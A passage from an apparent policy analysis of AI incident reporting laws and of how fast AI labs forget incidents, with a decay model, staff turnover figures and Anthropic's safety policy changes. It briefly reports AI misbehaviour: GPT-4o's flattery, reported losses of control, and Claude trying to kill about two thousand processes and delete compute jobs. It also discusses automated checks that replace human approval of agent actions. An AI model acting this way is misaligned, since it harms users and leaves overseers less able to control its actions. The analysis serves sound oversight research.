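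Illinois comes closest to requiring a review of past incidents. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying with the law's framework requirements. The framework covers responses to critical incidents, so an auditor would have good reason to ask what happened after the last one. The auditor must also make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). But a vague framework might be easy to comply with, and an auditor who finds a problem can't order the developer to fix it. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework.

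Law firms differ on whether developers must send Illinois their audit reports without being asked. Morrison Foerster writes that developers must send the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they must provide a copy on request. If officials have to request the report, a busy agency may never read it.

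The EU's system is better at prompting action in individual cases, because a report leads to an investigation. The Commission's draft templates also call for a final report on root causes, so the provider must return to the incident at least once. But nobody has to combine the reports that reach different authorities. If similar systems failed in France and Poland, each country could investigate its own case without noticing the pattern.

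Yearly reviews look promising because required inspections have reduced workplace injuries. But those inspectors could examine machines and order repairs, while the auditors in Illinois will check compliance with a written framework.

### What nine other industries suggest

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. The last column describes the three state laws in the same terms.

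| Design choice | Options | The US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Some of both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public report to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mostly safety, with theft of weights as a security case |
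| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near-miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Mostly confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Summaries, optional sharing and, in Illinois, audits |

Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because people are less likely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. Eight of the nine industries have more than independent databases, and the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

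Several reporting channels can catch incidents that one would miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. Information about an AI incident may be similarly scattered. The developer may hold the model's logs, while a client company knows how it used the model and a user knows what went wrong.

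In the later conference version of their study, Wei and Heim (2026) call aviation's NASA-run system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting, largely because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. By that standard, New York's office is poorly suited to receive voluntary reports because it is part of a financial regulator.

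Proposals for reporting AI near-misses differ mainly on whether reporting should be mandatory. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to require reports of all incidents and near-misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near-misses. The voluntary approach fits aviation's experience better. But an AI lab has more to lose from a report than a pilot does, so it would probably need some legal protection before it reported many near-misses voluntarily.

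### Objections to reporting

McGregor considers legal liability the main reason companies don't share incidents. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for a frank account of what went wrong. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue under their AI laws, but victims can still sue under other laws and may seek a company's records.

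McGregor proposes that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. This may get the problem fixed, but other companies would learn nothing from it. The company itself could also forget the incident. An engineer who finds an odd requirement five years later, with no account of the incident behind it, may reasonably remove it.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. The California and New York laws exempt incident reports from public records requests and keep trade secrets out of the yearly summaries. This addresses most of the concern but makes it harder for others to learn from incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which one an anonymised incident came from, so officials may remove the details that would help other developers avoid a similar incident.

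A wider duty to report could overwhelm officials with minor cases. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the burden, especially if people have to review each report by hand, but note the counterargument that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Aviation shows that a well-funded office can screen thousands of reports a month. Automated filters would help, but they would miss some incidents. In one study Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

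According to The Future Society's summary, reporting rules without enforcement document incidents faster but don't prevent them. The Future Society also says that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret what developers disclose, or the legal power to act on it. Regulators could gain the expertise by hiring more staff, but only legislators can give them the legal power.

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some details private, since a description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Wei and Heim therefore separate security incidents from safety incidents, where sharing is essential for learning. McGregor nevertheless wants governments to start with security, because they already know how to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws and companies object less. This is probably easier politically, but it would leave out failures like GPT-4o's flattery, which involved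 no security breach. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wide range of incident terms and create a path to federal reporting.

### Questions nobody has settled

Sidhu and colleagues list unsolved problems at every stage of handling incidents, from definition to analysis. One problem is deciding what reports are for. A short notice may be enough to tell officials that something needs investigating, but finding the cause requires logs and technical records. The three state laws require only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official who reads such a report two years later may learn that something happened but not how to prevent it from happening again.

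Another problem is how to classify incidents so that people can still find and compare them later. Categories based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". But if editors keep changing the categories, they can't compare one year with the next.

It is also unclear who should watch for incidents when the signs are spread across several companies, and how sensitive automated alarms should be. More sensitive alarms miss fewer incidents but go off falsely more often, and too many false alarms wear staff down.

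The hardest part of measuring forgetting is deciding how to count repeated failures. If the same model makes the same mistake at 1,000 companies, a database could record one incident or 1,000. If a developer fixes a fault and it returns a year later, editors might add the new reports to the old entry. The incident count would then stay the same, even though the fault's return may be the clearest sign that the developer has forgotten something.

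## A worked estimate of how fast AI incidents are discounted

No study has measured how fast AI labs forget an incident. Any estimate has to use rates from other hazards and from data on lab staff, so it can only show how much a lab would remember if it forgot at similar rates.

### A simple model of forgetting and review

Let M be the share of its original response to an incident that a lab still keeps up. M starts at 1 and then falls:

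dM/dt = −kM, where k = f + q

Here f is the rate at which people who stay forget the incident or relax about it, and q is the rate at which people who experienced it leave. If f is 0.3 a year and q is 0.2, then k, their sum, is 0.5. The lab loses 39% of what remains of its response each year, and the half-life is 1.4 years. If OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in faded at that rate, 61% of it would be left in July 2027 and 37% in July 2028.

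Reviews can slow the decline. Say the lab reviews the incident every τ years, and each review restores R, a fixed share of full memory. Memory eventually settles into a cycle in which each review puts back exactly what the lab has lost since the last one. The lowest point, L, comes just before a review:

(L + R)·e^(−kτ) = L, so L = R/(e^(kτ) − 1)

With k at 0.5 and a yearly review that restores 0.2, memory eventually cycles between 0.31 and 0.51. A lab that starts with full memory gets close to that cycle in about five years. If the review happens only every three years, memory falls to 0.06 before each one.

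### How quickly people leave AI labs

The venture capital firm SignalFire counted how many people hired by AI companies between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results for four companies. If a share s remains after two years, the yearly departure rate q is −ln(s)/2.

Growth matters too, because new staff never experienced the incident. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports growth rates from Zeki Data, which tracks researchers and engineers through public information. The last column below is rough because it combines the two sources, which cover different staff and periods.

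| Company | Still there after two years | Departure rate q (per year) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of staff who were there a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 152% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 27% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 97% | 42% |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | No figure | No figure |

At OpenAI's rate, half the people who experienced an incident would have left in about three and a half years. DeepMind's rate agrees with a separate count. Of the 29 people who wrote its 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, 13 have left, or about 0.12 a year. But Zeki's data suggest lower rates for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Combined with each lab's growth, these ratios imply a q of about 0.14 for OpenAI and 0.04 for Anthropic. None of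 these figures separates out safety staff.

Anthropic keeps its people longest, but it has the smallest share of staff who were there a year earlier because it has grown fastest. Counting growth as forgetting would raise k by 0.68 at OpenAI and 0.92 at Anthropic, more than any other factor in the model. The model should count growth if a lab relies on most of its staff to recognise a danger, but the number of newcomers hardly matters if one experienced engineer can stop a launch.

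Some people who leave one lab take what they know to another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as a single, tightly connected ecosystem but also warns that frequent departures interrupt projects that depend on institutional knowledge. Teams can also lose knowledge when people move within the company. DeepMind reportedly moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other work within a year, and those moves don't count towards q.

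### Which assumption matters most

There are no data on f for AI labs. In other fields, half-lives estimated from flood insurance imply a total loss rate of roughly 0.26 to 0.77 a year, and the half-life of lessons from failed rocket launches implies a rate of 0.12. These rates already include some turnover, so adding OpenAI's q of 0.2 to them overstates k a little. Even so, k at OpenAI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2, if nobody who stays forgets anything, to about 1, which would give a half-life anywhere from three and a half years down to eight months.

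AI labs are more like rocket makers than households. The rocket makers' rate would put k at about 0.3 and the half-life at just over two years. That is probably the better estimate for a lab's engineering lessons, but labs may be quicker to drop changes that cost money every month, such as extra reviewers.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. Memory can't rise above 1.

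| Assumptions | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, yearly review restores 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| k = 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| k = 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Review restores 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Review restores 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Review every six months | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Review every two years | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Review every three months restores 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

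Below the cap, average memory is R/(kτ), so it halves if forgetting is twice as fast, reviews are half as frequent, or each review restores half as much. The lowest point is more sensitive to k and τ than to R. Of the assumptions with any evidence behind them, k matters most. With a yearly review that restores 0.2, the lowest point is 0.57 if k is 0.3, the estimate based on rocket makers, and 0.12 if k is 1.

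But no evidence supports the value of R. A review that has become a formality might restore 0.02, and memory would then fall to 0.03 each year even if every review happened on time.

A lab has more control over how often it reviews. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 by August, with at least one version in between, so a lab releasing at that pace would hold a review about every three months if it did one at each release. As the last row shows, small quarterly reviews give the same average as one large yearly review, but a higher minimum.

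Some real reviews are nearly that frequent. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls for a public risk report every three to six months and an outside check on procedures about once a year. The company must describe in each report how its safeguards have changed since the previous one. That would catch a recently lapsed safeguard, but it doesn't require anyone to revisit an incident from three years ago.

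The interval between reviews can also grow. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the time between its main model evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that it had finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. In the model, doubling the interval halves average memory unless each review restores twice as much, and Anthropic was hoping for roughly that improvement in its reviews.

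### Do safeguards make people less careful?

Like the levee in Di Baldassarre and colleagues' model, an AI safeguard could make failures less alarming and less frequent, so that people forget the danger sooner. It might also encourage people to give a system more work and access, so that the rare failure that gets through does more damage.

The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, it used to ask users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

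Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers working with the agent were asked at some point to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic wanted to replace human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

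The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have read the least carefully from the start. And Anthropic published the results to justify removing the requests. Still, we would expect a drop like the one from 17% to 5% if a long run of harmless requests makes people stop looking.

The levee effect would make things worse overall only if use of the agent grew faster than protection improved. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers missed 910. If dangerous commands stay equally common and equally harmful, people could run almost eight times as many actions before more of those commands got through. Users at the business customers that adopted the check submitted only about 25% more code changes, far below an eightfold increase. But agents now run for hours unattended and may reach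 more important systems.

People add little once the check is in place. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve every step, but worries about the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. Willison had predicted that in 2026 coding agents would suffer a security disaster on the scale of Challenger.

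Unlike a levee, the check records every command it blocks, so it could help a lab that reads those records remember more. Anthropic described three near-misses among its own staff, including one in which Claude tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and delete computing jobs that were using hundreds of chips.

### Evidence against simple complacency

Experienced users approve more of an agent's actions without looking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

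Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but someone who has approved everything in advance has more reason to interrupt later. Many interruptions are unrelated to safety. In 17% of cases, people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help.

A later study makes complacency look less likely, because experts delegated more than novices and also recovered from trouble more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found 12 actions per instruction for experts, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

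However, an AI model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, so some of the result is built into the measure. Success meant finishing the task, which a user can do while overlooking a serious security flaw.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite automation research in which people often accepted wrong recommendations from AI and explanations did not reliably help. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. They hypothesize that routine success widens this gap and that serious failures may be too rare to close it, and they suggest making people justify high-impact approvals in their own words. They give no measured rate that could go into k.

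The data show that people stop checking individual actions, but not that they stop paying attention to danger in general. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so they may be saving their attention for decisions that seem to matter.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

A written commitment still applies after people forget the incident behind it, unless the company withdraws it. In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, 29 months later.

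Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds for stricter safeguards had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether they were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone.

The new policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises a delay in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every serious competitor has strong safeguards.

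Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found the change less drastic than it looked. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and an escape clause had already let it relax them if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they were particularly concerned that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, whereas Anthropic had added risk reports.

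Others were harsher. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, and none of its reasons involves forgetting. The reasons may be sound, but they may also have been easier to accept because nothing terrible had happened yet. NASA's managers also had reasons for cutting oversight in the quiet years after Challenger.

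One withdrawal provides almost no evidence about how long such commitments last. If a commitment has the same chance of ending each year, and one ends after 29 months, the 95% range for the half-life is about six months to 67 years. People also noticed this case because the commitment ended.

Not all changes since February have weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic also replaced firm commitments with nonbinding public goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it met one of them, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early.

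On 30 November, Anthropic paused anyway. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay in January if safety work hasn't progressed enough. Accounts differ on what was paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training.

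So a lab can show restraint even after dropping its promise to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was under growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time and that its shares rose on the news. Because investors welcomed the pause, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution were expensive, which is when a binding commitment would matter most.

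### Where floods are a poor guide

The chance of a flood in a given town stays fairly stable, so a lesson from a 1990 flood is still worth remembering. AI systems change much faster. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat programs, and some of the precautions that made sense then no longer do. In 2024, for example, it decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and operate on its own should lead to more tests but not automatically to stricter safeguards.

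A lab should therefore drop some lessons. Suppose lessons go out of date at a rate of 0.3 a year and the lab forgets them at a rate of 0.5. After two years, 55% of the lessons are still useful, but the lab remembers only 37%. If it forgets useful and outdated lessons at the same rate, 20% of the original lessons are both useful and remembered (0.55 × 0.37). A good review would raise that figure by retiring outdated lessons and keeping the others. The model can't represent this because it treats memory as a single quantity.

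Labs can also turn a lesson into an automated check, which keeps running until somebody changes it, whereas a household has to decide every year whether to renew its flood insurance. For such lessons k could be close to zero, though a check built for an old model may miss what a new model does.

AI incidents are also far more frequent than floods in any one town. California says that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. If a lab had 20 small incidents a year and each restored 0.01 of full memory, average memory in the basic case would double from 0.40 to 0.80. If the incidents instead made staff so used to failures that k doubled, average memory would fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

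It is unknown which effect is stronger. The Claude Code testers became less careful as requests piled up, although those requests were harmless. Mengesha and colleagues note that novel and dramatic incidents are the most likely to enter a public database, so a familiar kind of failure may drop out of the record while it is still happening. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that repeatedly reacting quickly to whatever is most visible weakens an institution's ability to prevent problems, which, if true, would make k rise with every alarm.

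Researchers could test this by comparing how strongly a lab responds to its first, tenth and fiftieth incident of the same kind. They would have to adjust for changes in public attention and usage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this with search data and miles driven by driverless cars. Researchers would also need labs' own records of small failures, and few of those records are public.
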